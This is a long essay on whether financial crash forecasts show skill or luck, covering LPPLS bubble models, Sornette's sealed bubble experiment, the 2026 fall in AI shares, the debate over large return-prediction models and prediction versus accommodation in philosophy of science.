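Critics of the method tested the pattern behind such forecasts without the seven-parameter fit, by measuring the time between the index's major lows. If the pattern holds, each interval is a constant fraction of the one before. The first four lows were 403, 182 and 97 trading days apart, which gives ratios of 0.45 and 0.53. Multiplying 97 by each ratio puts the next low 44 to 52 days later, and the October fall came after 44. The match is close, but the critics calculated it after the fall, so it is not evidence of what anyone forecast in September.

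The same arithmetic predicted another low about 20 trading days later, at the end of November, and perhaps one more 9 days after that, but neither occurred. The S&P 500 rebounded the day after the October fall and reached a new record about a month later. Under this method, the crash should come at the critical time, the date on which the lows converge. With a ratio of 0.45, the remaining intervals add up to about 36 trading days, which would put the critical time in mid-December and make the October fall only one of the lows leading up to it. Choosing which dips count as major also takes judgement. In Hong Kong's Hang Seng index, Laloux and colleagues found deep lows on the same five dates, but also at least two other obvious lows between the first and the second, so the ratio between intervals was not constant.

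They used the payoff of the 1997 bet to judge how surprising its success was. If option prices were roughly fair, a payoff of five to one means the market had already priced in about a 20% chance of such a fall. A forecaster without skill who made two forecasts, each with a 20% chance, would get at least one right 36% of the time.

### The descent that did not resume

At the end of August 2002, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou forecast that over the next two years the S&P 500 would recover somewhat and then resume its fall. They used what they call an anti-bubble, which is the LPPLS curve run backwards in time, with t − t_c in place of t_c − t. The critical time t_c marks the start of a decline, and the oscillations slow down as the market moves away from t_c.

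Sornette and Zhou reviewed the forecast in March 2003 in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent*. It had correctly predicted the recovery until the end of 2002 but missed the severe drop that followed, which they attributed to uncertainty about the coming war in Iraq. They added that the errors were no larger than those inside the original fitting window, and that the forecast should be judged over the whole period up to the summer of 2004. It failed that test because the S&P 500 rose by about a quarter, from about 916 at the end of August 2002 to about 1,141 at the end of June 2004.

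Anders Johansen, Sornette's earlier co-author, objected that Sornette and Zhou had dropped the requirement that the exponent m be below 1. They replied that m was a weak guide to bubbles and that they preferred to let the data determine it. That is reasonable in exploratory work, but it allows the formula to fit a wider range of declines. They also cite two correct forecasts of turning points in Japan's Nikkei index from an earlier anti-bubble analysis. These deserve some weight, though the same group made and scored the forecasts.

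### Sealed forecasts

Sornette's group at ETH Zurich made a much more careful attempt with the Financial Bubble Experiment, which it began on 2 November 2009. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) hypothesized that bubbles can be diagnosed before they end, and that forecasters can predict a range of dates for the end more reliably than chance. They wanted to publish without moving markets or inviting legal trouble, so they sealed the forecasts.

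1. The team writes a document that names an asset and gives the dates between which its bubble should end.
2. It runs the document through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing a single letter in the file changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file.
3. It posts only the fingerprint on a public preprint server, which records the date.
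4. On a day announced in advance, it releases the document. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the file is the original.

Each update of the public list repeated all the earlier fingerprints, so the group could not drop a failed forecast unnoticed. A dishonest forecaster could still publish fingerprints of opposite forecasts in two places and reveal only the more accurate one. To address this, the group stated that it ran no parallel experiment elsewhere.

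Each week the team fitted the LPPLS curve to many windows of thousands of price series and kept the assets with the strongest pattern as candidates. It then calculated two forecast ranges for each asset from the fitted critical times, including those from artificial variants of the prices. The team gave the bubble a 90% chance of ending between the 5% and 95% quantiles and a 60% chance of ending between the 20% and 80% quantiles. Ranges calculated this way tend to understate the uncertainty of the critical time.

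In the first round, the team sealed forecasts for three assets on 2 November 2009 and a forecast for cotton on 23 December, and opened all four on 3 May 2010.

| Asset | 90% window | Share of the period after the forecast inside the window | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Ibovespa share index | 19 Oct to 17 Dec 2009 | 26% | growth gave way to a plateau; an 11% fall came about two weeks after the window closed |
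| Merrill Lynch index of euro corporate bonds | 11 Oct 2009 to 9 Feb 2010 | 56% | growth slowed from 20% to 9.1% a year in August and September 2009, before the window opened |
| Gold | 13 Oct 2009 to 7 Sep 2010 | 100% | a 13% fall in 68 days |
| Cotton futures | 5 Dec 2009 to 9 Apr 2010 | 86% | a 12% fall in 32 days, then a strong rebound |

The group was fairly modest about its results. It counted Brazil and gold as successes, said the bond bubble had ended just before the forecast, and called cotton a partial success or a partial failure. It also said a "bubble index" developed since November would have kept the bonds off the list. That may be true, but an improvement found after the outcome cannot change the first round's score.

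*The Financial Bubble Experiment*, a press release from ETH Zurich, was less accurate. It stated that all four assets had shown a clear regime shift, although the report found no clear one for cotton. It also dated the first forecasts to 23 November, three weeks too late, and extended Brazil's narrow window to November 2010 instead of November 2009. In the results, it gave the wide windows a probability of 95%, although it had correctly given 90% earlier.

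### How many hits would chance have produced?

Suppose the press release had been right and all four forecasts had come true. If a forecast window would contain such an event by chance a quarter of the time, the probability of four lucky hits is 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. That probability rises to 6% if the chance is one half, and to 32% if it is three-quarters. Four hits could therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on this base rate, which the experiment did not measure.

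The forecast windows allow a rough estimate of the chance of a lucky hit. If each asset had exactly one turning point, equally likely on any day between the forecast and 27 April 2010, when the team's data end, that chance is the share of the period inside the window, as listed in the table. The gold forecast could not miss, because its window was still open when the team announced the results. The published method was to use only critical times within six months of the last price, but gold's window ran for more than ten months. Gold's fall also began inside the narrower window, but that window covered 64% of the period.

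On these assumptions, all four windows would catch their turning points by luck 12% of the time, and at least three would do so 60% of the time. The group's own report supports at most three hits, even if cotton counts as a full hit. Brazil is the strongest of these, since its window had about a one in four chance of catching the turning point by luck.

Assuming that every asset had a turning point overstates how often forecasts would succeed by chance, but the scoring made turning points easy to find. The team had deliberately not defined success in advance, and later judged a "regime shift" by three measures: the largest fall from a peak after the forecast, the share of days with rising prices, and a smoothed growth rate.

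The largest fall is a weak test because volatile prices often fall a long way by chance. In a random walk without drift whose daily moves have a standard deviation of 1%, the price falls at least 11% from a peak within 120 trading days 57% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1.5%, it does so 89% of the time. The other two measures cannot date a change precisely, because the growth rate on any day came from prices up to 60 or 90 days on either side of it, and the share of rising days covered up to 90 days before it. Brazil's window was only 59 days long, so these measures cannot show with any confidence that growth stopped inside it rather than a few weeks before or after.

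### Seven assets, then twenty-seven

For the second round, the group used data up to 12 May 2010, posted the fingerprint on 31 May and released the document on 1 November. Volume II of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) lists seven assets. It classed cotton, gold and oil futures, all priced in Swiss francs, as bubbles but gave no end date for them. Gold was listed as a bubble again nine days after the team had announced that the gold bubble had changed regime.

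The other four had 90% windows of 16 May to 22 July for palladium, 23 May to 16 September for platinum, 28 May to 19 August for the Nasdaq, and 13 May to 22 August for an index of US property companies. All four windows had opened before the fingerprint became public.

The group posted its final analysis on its own website, and the dated public record contains the windows but no scores. The Nasdaq forecast would count as a miss if the end of a bubble means its peak, but as a hit if it means a large fall. The index peaked on 23 April, before the forecast and five weeks before the 90% window opened. It then fell about 17% by 2 July, inside the 90% window but just before the 60% window, which ran from 5 July to 12 August. By 1 November it was back within about 1% of its April peak.

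The third round, Volume III of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky, 2010), was the largest. It covers 27 assets, 25 of them with windows, including the FTSE 100, the Hang Seng, Starbucks shares, sugar and the Australian dollar. The team used prices up to 10 November 2010, posted the fingerprint on 12 November and opened the document on 2 May 2011. It then scored each forecast 1, 0 or −1, calling the scores "somewhat subjective". At least 15 of the 25 end dates scored 1, and three scored −1: Taiwan's share index, Starbucks and the equipment company United Rentals.

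This record is less impressive than it looks because, for most of the assets, one market-wide correction around the publication date fell within a forecast window that was already open. Woodard and colleagues marked at least 20 of the 25 assets as having had a major correction within three days of 10 November, and they acknowledged that the outcomes were correlated. Of the 25 wide windows, 23 had opened by the time the fingerprint appeared.

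Correlated hits provide much less evidence than the same number of independent hits. If every pair of n outcomes has a correlation ρ, the average hit rate is only as reliable as one from n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent forecasts. With 25 forecasts and ρ = 0.5, that is about two. Scoring assets that the method had not flagged, in the same way and over the same windows, would have been a useful control, since many of them presumably fell in the same week.

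Cotton had the most precise forecast of the round, a 60% window of two days, 12 and 13 November. The price fell at that time, and the forecast scored 1. But cotton futures then climbed to a record above $2 a pound in March 2011, two months before the team opened the document. The Nasdaq-100, which also scored 1 for its end date, was higher at the end of April 2011 than on the day of the forecast. A trader with a short horizon might have profited from a warning of this kind of correction, but it is far from what most people mean by the end of a bubble.

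Sornette and colleagues explained in the first round that they didn't aim at major crashes because those come only once or twice a decade, too rarely to test within an academic career. Choosing smaller events gave them more data, but smaller events also happen more often by chance.

### Shanghai in 2015

The Shanghai Composite index peaked on 12 June 2015 and fell more than 43% by 26 August. Sornette and others had published a diagnosis while the bubble was growing, and the same group assessed its own performance in a paper later that year. Most of the detailed numbers cited come from work after the crash, such as the end dates that Filimonov and colleagues reported in 2016.

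Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble*, concluded that the LPPLS model could predict the critical day well as early as two months before the crash. Their result comes from a backtest on prices from early 2014 to June 2015, a period that someone would choose only after knowing when the bubble began and ended.

Their filter also limits the possible dates, whatever the prices are. It accepts a critical time only if it falls after the end of the window, by no more than a third of the window's length. A window from early 2014 to mid-April 2015 covers about 15 months, so the filter accepts only dates in the following five months. The middle of that range is the end of June, about two weeks after the actual peak. A date drawn at random from the range would therefore have looked fairly good on average.

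### The fall in AI shares in 2026

Shares tied to artificial intelligence fell sharply from October 2026. The Nasdaq Composite was about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in a November article, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was about 48% below its peak by 27 November, CFi.CN reported in *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026).

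Many people had warned of a fall like this. AP's *Is there an AI bubble?* reported in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw a growing risk in technology share prices. The economist Storm, in a paper in print by December 2025, wrote that the bubble in AI data centres "will pop", a claim more about investment than share prices. Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, wrote in January that the US stock market had long been in a bubble, which he defines as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend, and that it would burst "sooner or later". In September, weeks before the fall, CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* reported that some Wall Street analysts thought the run was coming to an end.

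None of these is a forecast in the sense of the Financial Bubble Experiment, which requires a stated event and a time window, so that the forecast can fail. Grantham's "sooner or later", for example, has no end date. In May 2026, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* was more specific about where the danger lay. It named private AI companies, small application firms and speculative data-centre projects, and judged that the largest listed suppliers of AI infrastructure had substantial support from their revenues. Nvidia is one of those suppliers, and its shares still nearly halved. The fall does not refute that judgement, since a price can fall for many reasons, but it does not count as a successful prediction either.

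High valuations also give little help with timing. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* compared share valuations with later returns and found that expensive markets clearly did worse over the next ten years, but that valuations had no correlation with returns over the next year.

### A bubble probability of 97%, or 40%

The most widely quoted figure was a 97% probability that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026, compared with 94% before the dot-com crash. It came from Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge, who used language models to read 170 years of *The Economist*. Of some 796,000 articles, about 468,000 discussed financial markets in substance, and the models scored these for signs of speculation, as Wilkins (2026) explains in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. The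 researchers compared the scores with 22 known bubbles in ten countries.

The 97% figure comes from one of three statistical models, and the other two gave about 40%, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026). A probability of 97% is odds of about 32 to 1, and 40% is odds of 2 to 3, so the first model's odds are nearly 50 times those of the other two for the same articles.

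A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. CFi.CN reports that the index gave a signal in 74% of bubble periods. If a fifth of all months belong to bubbles and the index also gives a signal in 1% of the other months, a signal means a 95% probability of a bubble. If this false alarm rate is 10%, the probability is 65%, and at 28% it is 40%. The probability depends mostly on the false alarm rate, which is hard to measure because the record contains only 22 bubbles and historians can disagree about which periods were not bubbles.

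The study found that false alarms are common among journalists. On average, their articles implied a 20% chance of a major collapse within six months, while the actual frequency was 5.7%. Toby Nangle of the Financial Times, quoted in Roush's *Business journalists and bubbles* (2026), reports that the implied chance never fell below 12% and that warnings appeared in every month of the 170 years. Any crash in that period therefore came after a published warning. The researchers respond by asking whether warnings are unusually strong for their time, which is a sensible correction.

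The 97% estimate describes September, but coverage of it dates from mid-November onwards, when the fall was well under way, so it was not an advance forecast of the fall. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, advised business leaders on 25 November to prepare for a crash. The 97% is also a probability of being in a bubble, and neither it nor the 40% is the chance of an imminent crash. Estimates can also move with prices. According to CFi.CN, the finance scholar Owen Lamont, who had not believed in an AI bubble, recently raised to 70% his probability that US shares are in one.

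### Why one fall cannot vindicate a method

Even if the autumn's losses proved that AI shares had been in a bubble, the model that put the probability of a bubble at 97% would have given the truth 2.4 times as much probability as the models that put it at 40%. An observer who had trusted them equally should then favour the first by 2.4 to 1, which is a mild preference. The real ratio is smaller, because a fall does not prove a bubble.

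If a method forecasts the fall itself, a hit can multiply the odds in its favour by at most one divided by the probability that the fall would have happened anyway. For the 1997 bet, with its market probability of 20%, the limit is five. Correctly forecasting a 12% drop in the Nasdaq is much weaker evidence, because in a random walk without drift and with daily moves of 1.3%, a fall of that size from a peak occurs at some point in 95% of years. A general upward drift lowers that figure, but a forecast that the Nasdaq would fall 12% from a peak at some time in 2026 would still have been very likely to come true without any skill. A forecast that Nvidia would halve within a stated two months would have been much less likely to come true by chance.

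The number of forecasters also matters, as in the mail fraud with 10,240 recipients. If enough people each name a different month, one of them will be right about the next crash. The wrong forecasts are easily forgotten, as the 1995 bond forecast nearly was.

Separating skill from luck requires a series of forecasts made under one rule. Suppose a method's forecast windows contain the event 60% of the time, and chance alone would give 30%. An ordinary test at the 5% level then needs 17 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each forecast concerned a major crash, and these come once or twice a decade, collecting 17 would take 85 to 170 years.

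## Do models with more parameters ever forecast better?

Outside finance, models with more parameters often forecast better. Neural networks that recognise images or produce text can have far more parameters than training examples, and many predict new cases well even though they fit the training examples almost exactly. This seems to contradict the calculation that each extra parameter adds σ²/n to the error on new data.

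### Beyond a perfect fit

That calculation assumes more observations than parameters. Suppose a regression uses T months of data to forecast returns from P features, which are numbers known in advance. When P equals T, usually exactly one set of coefficients reproduces all T returns, including their noise. These coefficients are often huge, because only extreme combinations of the features fit every noisy value.

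When a model has more parameters than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. Analysts usually choose the smallest set, the one with the lowest sum of squares. Suppose the only observation is a return of 2% in a month when two features both equalled 1. The coefficients 2 and 0 fit it, as do 10 and −8, but the smallest solution is 1 and 1. With 100 features that all equalled 1, the smallest solution gives each a coefficient of 0.02. If the features later vary independently, the noise in that one return is spread over 100 small effects that largely cancel.

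For independent, normally distributed features that predict nothing, the average squared error on new data is σ²[1 + P/(T − P − 1)] when P is below T − 1, and σ²[1 + T/(P − T − 1)] when P is above T + 1. With 12 months of data, this gives:

| Features | Error on new data |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2σ² |
| 6 | 2.2σ² |
| 10 | 11σ² |
| 14 | 13σ² |
| 24 | 2.1σ² |
| 120 | 1.1σ² |
| 12,000 | 1.001σ² |

If the features predict something, the forecast error first falls as parameters are added, because the model becomes able to follow the pattern. The error then climbs to a peak where the number of parameters, P, is close to the number of training observations, T, and falls again beyond it. Statisticians call this double descent. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, found this peak in forecasts of the US stock market, with training windows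 of 12, 60 and 120 months.

In the table, the second descent ends at σ², which is also the error from always forecasting zero. The largest model comes close to that error only because its forecasts are nearly zero.

A real pattern changes this less than one might hope. Let r² be the variance of the predictable part of returns and c the ratio P/T. For equally variable, independent features and c above 1, the error in large samples is

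σ² + σ²/(c − 1) + r²(1 − 1/c)

The last term is the part of the pattern that the smallest solution misses. Always forecasting zero has an error of σ² + r², so the regression beats it only if r²/σ² exceeds c/(c − 1), which is always more than 1. The predictable part of monthly returns is at most a few percent of the noise, far below that threshold. Large models can do much better when a few strong features carry the pattern and many weak ones absorb the noise, a case statisticians call benign overfitting.

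### Shrinkage

Ridge regression makes the preference for small coefficients explicit. It minimizes

(1/T) × (sum of squared residuals) + z × (sum of squared coefficients)

The penalty z sets the amount of shrinkage, and the smallest exact fit is the limit as z approaches zero. A model with many features can still be very simple if z is large. Guo and colleagues compare a model with 1,000 features and a penalty of 10⁹ to one with 15 features and no penalty. The larger model has about 1 effective parameter and in practice estimates only the average return, while the smaller one has 16 effective parameters.

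In the example with equally variable features, the best penalty is cσ²/r². As the pattern weakens, this penalty grows without limit and the forecast approaches the average return in the training window. With the best penalty, the peak at P = T disappears and the model can have many features without harm.

### Twelve months of data and 12,000 features

The best-known case for large models of stock returns is *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024). They argue that because nobody knows the true relation between predictors and returns, a small model is almost certainly wrong, and a large one can approximate that relation more closely. They prove that, under their assumptions, forecasts and trading results keep improving as features are added beyond the number of observations, and they recommend the largest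 model an analyst can compute, with shrinkage.

To test this, they forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 1930 to 2020 with 15 standard predictors, such as the dividend yield, inflation and the previous month's return. They drew 15 random weights and took the sine and cosine of twice the weighted sum of the predictors. Each draw produced two features, so 6,000 draws produced 12,000. Every month they estimated the regression on only the last 12 months, forecast the next month's return, and held a position in the market proportional to the forecast. They repeated the procedure with 1,000 sets of random weights and averaged the results.

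| Model, 12-month windows | Out-of-sample R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 predictors, almost no shrinkage | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| 15 predictors, z = 1,000 | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12,000 features, z = 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The information ratio is the average return that a fixed holding of the market cannot explain, divided by the standard deviation of that unexplained return. Its t-statistic was 2.9 for the largest model. The strategy's Sharpe ratio of 0.47 is no better than the 0.51 that Guo and colleagues report for holding the market from 1931 to 2020. The gain would come from combining the strategy with the market, which in the best proportions would give a Sharpe ratio of about 0.6.

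Most of the improvement in the table comes from shrinkage, since the 15 plain predictors have nearly the same ratios once z is large. Kelly and colleagues point out that the two strategies still differ. The larger model has an information ratio of 0.26 relative to the smaller one (t = 2.5), and its worst monthly loss is half as large.

### Earning money from forecasts with a negative R²

The forecasts in the second row of the table have an R² of −3.8%, which is worse than a benchmark that uses no predictors, yet the strategy based on them made money. This is because R² is lower when forecasts are the wrong size, while the Sharpe ratio does not depend on their overall size.

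Suppose the true expected return varies from month to month and accounts for 1% of the variance of returns. An analyst who forecasts it exactly has an R² of 1% against a forecast of zero. Another analyst's forecasts are always five times the true value, so their R² is −15%. If both hold positions proportional to their forecasts, the second earns five times as much on average with five times the risk, so both have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.35.

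A strategy can be valuable even if its forecasts have a negative R², but a negative R² is not evidence of value, because forecasts made of noise have one too. A positive Sharpe ratio is weak evidence of timing skill in a market that usually rises. Kelly and colleagues report that their strategy rarely bet against the market, so the information ratio is the fairer measure of its timing skill.

### Where the forecasts come from

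Nagel's *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025) explains how a regression could succeed with only 12 months of data. When there are more features than months, the forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the window, and each month's weight depends on how closely its predictors resemble the current ones. With thousands of the random features the regression uses, the similarity of two months is approximately exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their predictor values, so it is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1.

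Most of the predictors change slowly. This month's dividend yield, for example, is usually closer to last month's than to the one 11 months ago. The regression therefore gives recent returns the largest weights, and its forecast is high after the market has risen, a pattern traders call momentum. When the predictors are volatile, the distances between their values in different months grow and all the weights shrink, so the strategy takes smaller positions. Nagel concludes that the regression is close to a momentum strategy timed by volatility, and that it would be one whether or not momentum was profitable.

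Nagel tested a rule that uses no random features. It gives the last 12 returns weights that decline in a straight line from 12/78 to 1/78, then divides the weighted sum by the average variance of the predictors. The rule had an information ratio of 0.39, against 0.26 for the model with 12,000 random features in the same test. After controlling for the rule, the t-statistic of the large model's extra return fell from 2.4 to 0.9.

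Nagel also ran two tests on altered data. In the first, he added artificial shocks to the market's returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A method that learned from its training data should have stopped betting on momentum. The regression still gave recent returns positive weights, and its information ratio fell to −0.19. That loss is not quite significant on its own (t = −1.8), but it is what the fixed weights would produce. In the second test, he randomly reversed the sign of the monthly surprises in each predictor, which destroyed much of the information about returns but kept the predictors' persistence and volatility. The information ratio was still 0.23, almost as high as with the real predictors.

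Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after adding an intercept, which Kelly and colleagues had left out. The intercept is the constant term that lets a regression forecast the average return when the features are uninformative. With an intercept and a penalty of z = 1,000, the strategy's returns had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a strategy that used only the average return of the last 12 months. Choosing the penalty each month from the data available at the time gave the largest allowed value, 10⁹, in 48% of months. From 1975 to 2020, the strategy with z = 1,000 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.35, compared with 0.56 for holding the market.

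### The replies, and what remains in dispute

Other critics questioned how the results were averaged. According to Nagel, Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that an average of Sharpe ratios over 1,000 sets of random weights is not a return an investor could have earned. Daniel Buncic found in 2025 that the advantage of larger models disappears if the forecasts are averaged before the Sharpe ratio is computed. At least six papers had challenged the findings by August 2025, according to Brown's *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (2025).

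Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or evidence. They answer Buncic that an average of many small models is itself a large model. This is a fair point, and it means that his comparison cannot show that small models are as good as large ones. Nagel adds that the order of averaging hardly matters for the largest models, so this dispute does not affect the 12,000-feature result.

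It is harder to say whether momentum explains the strategy's returns. The original article had already compared the strategy with ordinary 12-month momentum and found a significant extra return. It also reported that the most useful predictors were the fastest-moving ones, such as last month's market return, which does not fit an explanation based on slow predictors. But ordinary momentum, unlike Nagel's rule, does not account for the predictors' volatility.

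Kelly and Malamud also ran the regression on artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones, and it lost its advantage. Nagel objects that these predictors had constant volatility, so the test also removed the volatility timing. Both sides' results are consistent with a strategy that depends on changes in predictor volatility. The two sides disagree about whether the regression discovered that these changes matter or had the rule built in. The test with artificial reversals favours Nagel, although he accepts that a flexible model could in principle learn something from volatility, which his other test left intact.

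Returns alone are unlikely to show whether the large model has any skill beyond Nagel's rule. After accounting for that rule, the model has an information ratio of 0.10. If that were its true value, the expected t-statistic would take nearly 400 years of data to reach 2. The failure of one strategy also doesn't show that returns are unpredictable. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses up to 20,000 random features for a different purpose, to estimate a lower bound on how much predictability exists, including what a model cannot learn from a limited sample.

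Nagel agrees that there are sound theoretical reasons to expect a large model with appropriate shrinkage to beat an artificially small one, but he argues that 12 monthly returns contain too little information for the advantage to appear.

### Forecasting competitions

The M competitions, organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis since 1982, compare methods on the same data. In M4 and M5, complex methods won when they could learn from thousands of related series. M4, in 2018, had 100,000 series from business, economics and other fields. All six pure machine-learning entries did worse than a plain average of three simple smoothing methods. The winner combined one of those smoothing methods with a neural network trained on many series at once, and beat that average by nearly 10%. In M5, in 2020, entrants forecast the sales of Walmart products. The best entries, mostly decision-tree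 models trained across products and shops, beat the best simple benchmark by more than 20%.

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes M6, a live contest that tested whether this carries over to financial markets. It covered 50 large US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. Teams submitted forecasts and a portfolio twelve times, every four weeks from March 2022 to January 2023. For each asset, they gave the probabilities that its return over the next four weeks would rank in the lowest fifth of the 100, the second fifth, and so on.

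The benchmark forecast gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth, and the benchmark portfolio held all 100 assets equally. Of the 226 teams, 163 competed for the full year.

| Result over the year | Teams | Share of 163 |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate forecasts than the benchmark | 38 | 23.3% |
| Better risk-adjusted return than the benchmark | 47 | 28.8% |
| Both | 11 | 6.7% |

The 11 teams that beat both benchmarks improved forecast accuracy by at most 2.2%. Forecasting skill had almost no correlation with investment results across teams (0.04). Complex methods had no clear advantage. Among the top fifth of forecasting teams, 14 used machine learning and 12 used conventional time series methods.

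The best forecasts were probably not all luck. Three teams beat the benchmark in all 12 periods, while the expected number would have been 0.04 if each team had an even chance in every period. But a team could beat this benchmark without knowing which assets would rise. A calm bond fund seldom has one of the 20 best or 20 worst returns, so a team could gain accuracy by moving probability towards the middle ranks for calm assets and towards the extremes for volatile ones. Volatility is much easier to forecast than returns because it clusters.

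Even the 38 teams that forecast better than the benchmark were overconfident, as outcomes they considered highly probable happened less often than they predicted. The average of all the teams' forecasts beat the benchmark, plausibly because averaging, like shrinkage, makes extreme forecasts more moderate.

### A neural network trained on LPPLS fits

Some researchers now combine the LPPLS model with a much larger one. In *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, Cao, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, to predict a "Bubble Score" for US real estate shares up to five days ahead. The score is the gap between the log price and a fitted LPPLS curve, plus measures of the share's prominence in the news and the news's tone. A price far above the curve counts as a bubble, whereas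 in the LPPLS model the curve itself describes the bubble.

Cao and colleagues tested a strategy that sold a share short when its predicted score was high and bought it when the score was very negative. Their data run from January 2018 to December 2024. They report an average annual return of 34.1%, and their abstract gives the period as 2018 to 2024. But the backtest of the transformer covers only the 14 months from November 2023 to December 2024, which was one phase of the market.

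The strategy's median return per share was 21.5% a year, so a few shares account for much of the average. By the researchers' own figures, the S&P 500 returned more over the same months, at 27.2% a year. They tested five forecast horizons for each share and identified the best one afterwards. Their main example, the property broker Anywhere Real Estate, returned 85.8% a year at its best horizon, from three trades.

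The most serious concern is that the scores may depend on later prices. Cao and colleagues correctly split the data by date into training, tuning and test periods, and they scale each gap using only earlier gaps. But they do not describe refitting the LPPLS curve as time passes, and their charts show a single fitted curve for each share. If they fitted that curve to the whole period, the score for a day in 2021 depends on prices up to 2024.

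Such a leak would create profits even when prices are unpredictable. Suppose a price follows a random walk without drift, and a trader's position each day equals the average price over the whole period minus today's price. If the trader used only past prices, the expected profit would be zero. But the average includes future prices, so the trader would gain, on average, half the sum of the squared daily price changes. A curve fitted to the whole period would give a similar advantage. This may be why a simpler version of the strategy, which traded directly on the score without the transformer, made money on 30 of 32 shares. Refitting the curve every day on past prices alone would show how much of the profit remains without the leak.

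The transformer's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the actual scores one day ahead and 0.61 five days ahead. Gaps between prices and an LPPLS curve persist strongly from day to day, so a no-change forecast of the score might do better. Cao and colleagues do not report that comparison.

### When extra parameters help

Shrinkage makes a large number of parameters harmless only if it pulls the forecast towards a sensible default, such as the average return. The usual limits on the LPPLS parameters instead exclude ordinary exponential growth, so every permitted curve accelerates towards an end date. Ridge-style shrinkage would pull m towards 1 and C towards 0 unless the prices strongly favoured a bubble. With 7 parameters and a few hundred prices, the LPPLS model also has far too few parameters for the second descent, which occurs when parameters outnumber observations.

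The relation a model learns also has to last. Shops sell more before Christmas every year, so a model of sales can use last year's pattern, but a pattern in returns can fade as investors trade on it. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the information ratio fell by about half after 1974. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) repeats their 12-month experiment with 600 features to study forecasts when such relations change. Shrinkage limits the damage when a relation changes, but it cannot recover the new relation.

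Pooling many series gives a flexible model more data, provided the series share a pattern. Nagel contrasts the market-forecasting strategy with a related method that uses the returns of thousands of individual shares. That method did better with 360 months of data than with 12, which suggests it was learning from the data, whereas the market strategy did best with the shortest window.

Crash researchers could pool across bubbles in the same way. Johansen and Sornette expect only m and ω to recur from one bubble to the next, yet the standard method estimates both afresh each time. Fitting 30 bubbles separately takes 210 parameters, and sharing m and ω across them would take 152. Sharing them would also help to estimate the end date, t_c, because t_c and ω could no longer shift together. The gain depends on whether bubbles share these values, and the wide published range for ω suggests that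 they are only roughly similar.

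## When does fitting past episodes support a dynamical model?

Pooling bubbles makes sense only if one process produced them all. The LPPLS derivation describes such a process, in which imitation among traders strengthens, the danger of a crash grows and the price accelerates to compensate for that risk. A model of this kind, which specifies how a system changes from one moment to the next, is called a dynamical model. A curve can follow old prices closely even if no such process exists. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century over the broader question of how far a good fit to existing data supports a theory.

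### Predicting a fact or adjusting to it

A theory accommodates a fact if someone adjusted the theory to match it, and predicts the fact if the theory matched without adjustment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the early dispute over whether prediction counts for more. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes should impress only the uninformed. John Maynard Keynes later called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that reason, not the timing, makes the hypothesis more credible.

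The philosopher Patrick Maher devised an example that makes Keynes's position harder to accept. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, records the results and predicts heads for the next toss. Another predicts all 100 tosses beforehand and gets the first 99 right. The two lists are identical, yet almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person very probably has a method that works, while the first has only copied down results already seen. An analyst who fits a curve to the prices before a known crash is like the first person.

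Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the advantage of prediction over accommodation to the risk of overfitting. They imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny builds her theory from the first part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all the data. Because data contain noise, Annie's theory may fit them better than a true theory would. Penny's success with the later data is evidence that she did not overfit the earlier data.

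On this view, prediction matters only as a sign of how someone built a theory. If both scientists propose the same theory, or if an outsider can calculate how accurate each theory's predictions should be, it makes no difference who saw which data. Malcolm Forster and Sober had proposed a way to calculate this in 1994 using Akaike's criterion (AIC), which penalizes each parameter and so gives a practical reason to prefer simpler models.

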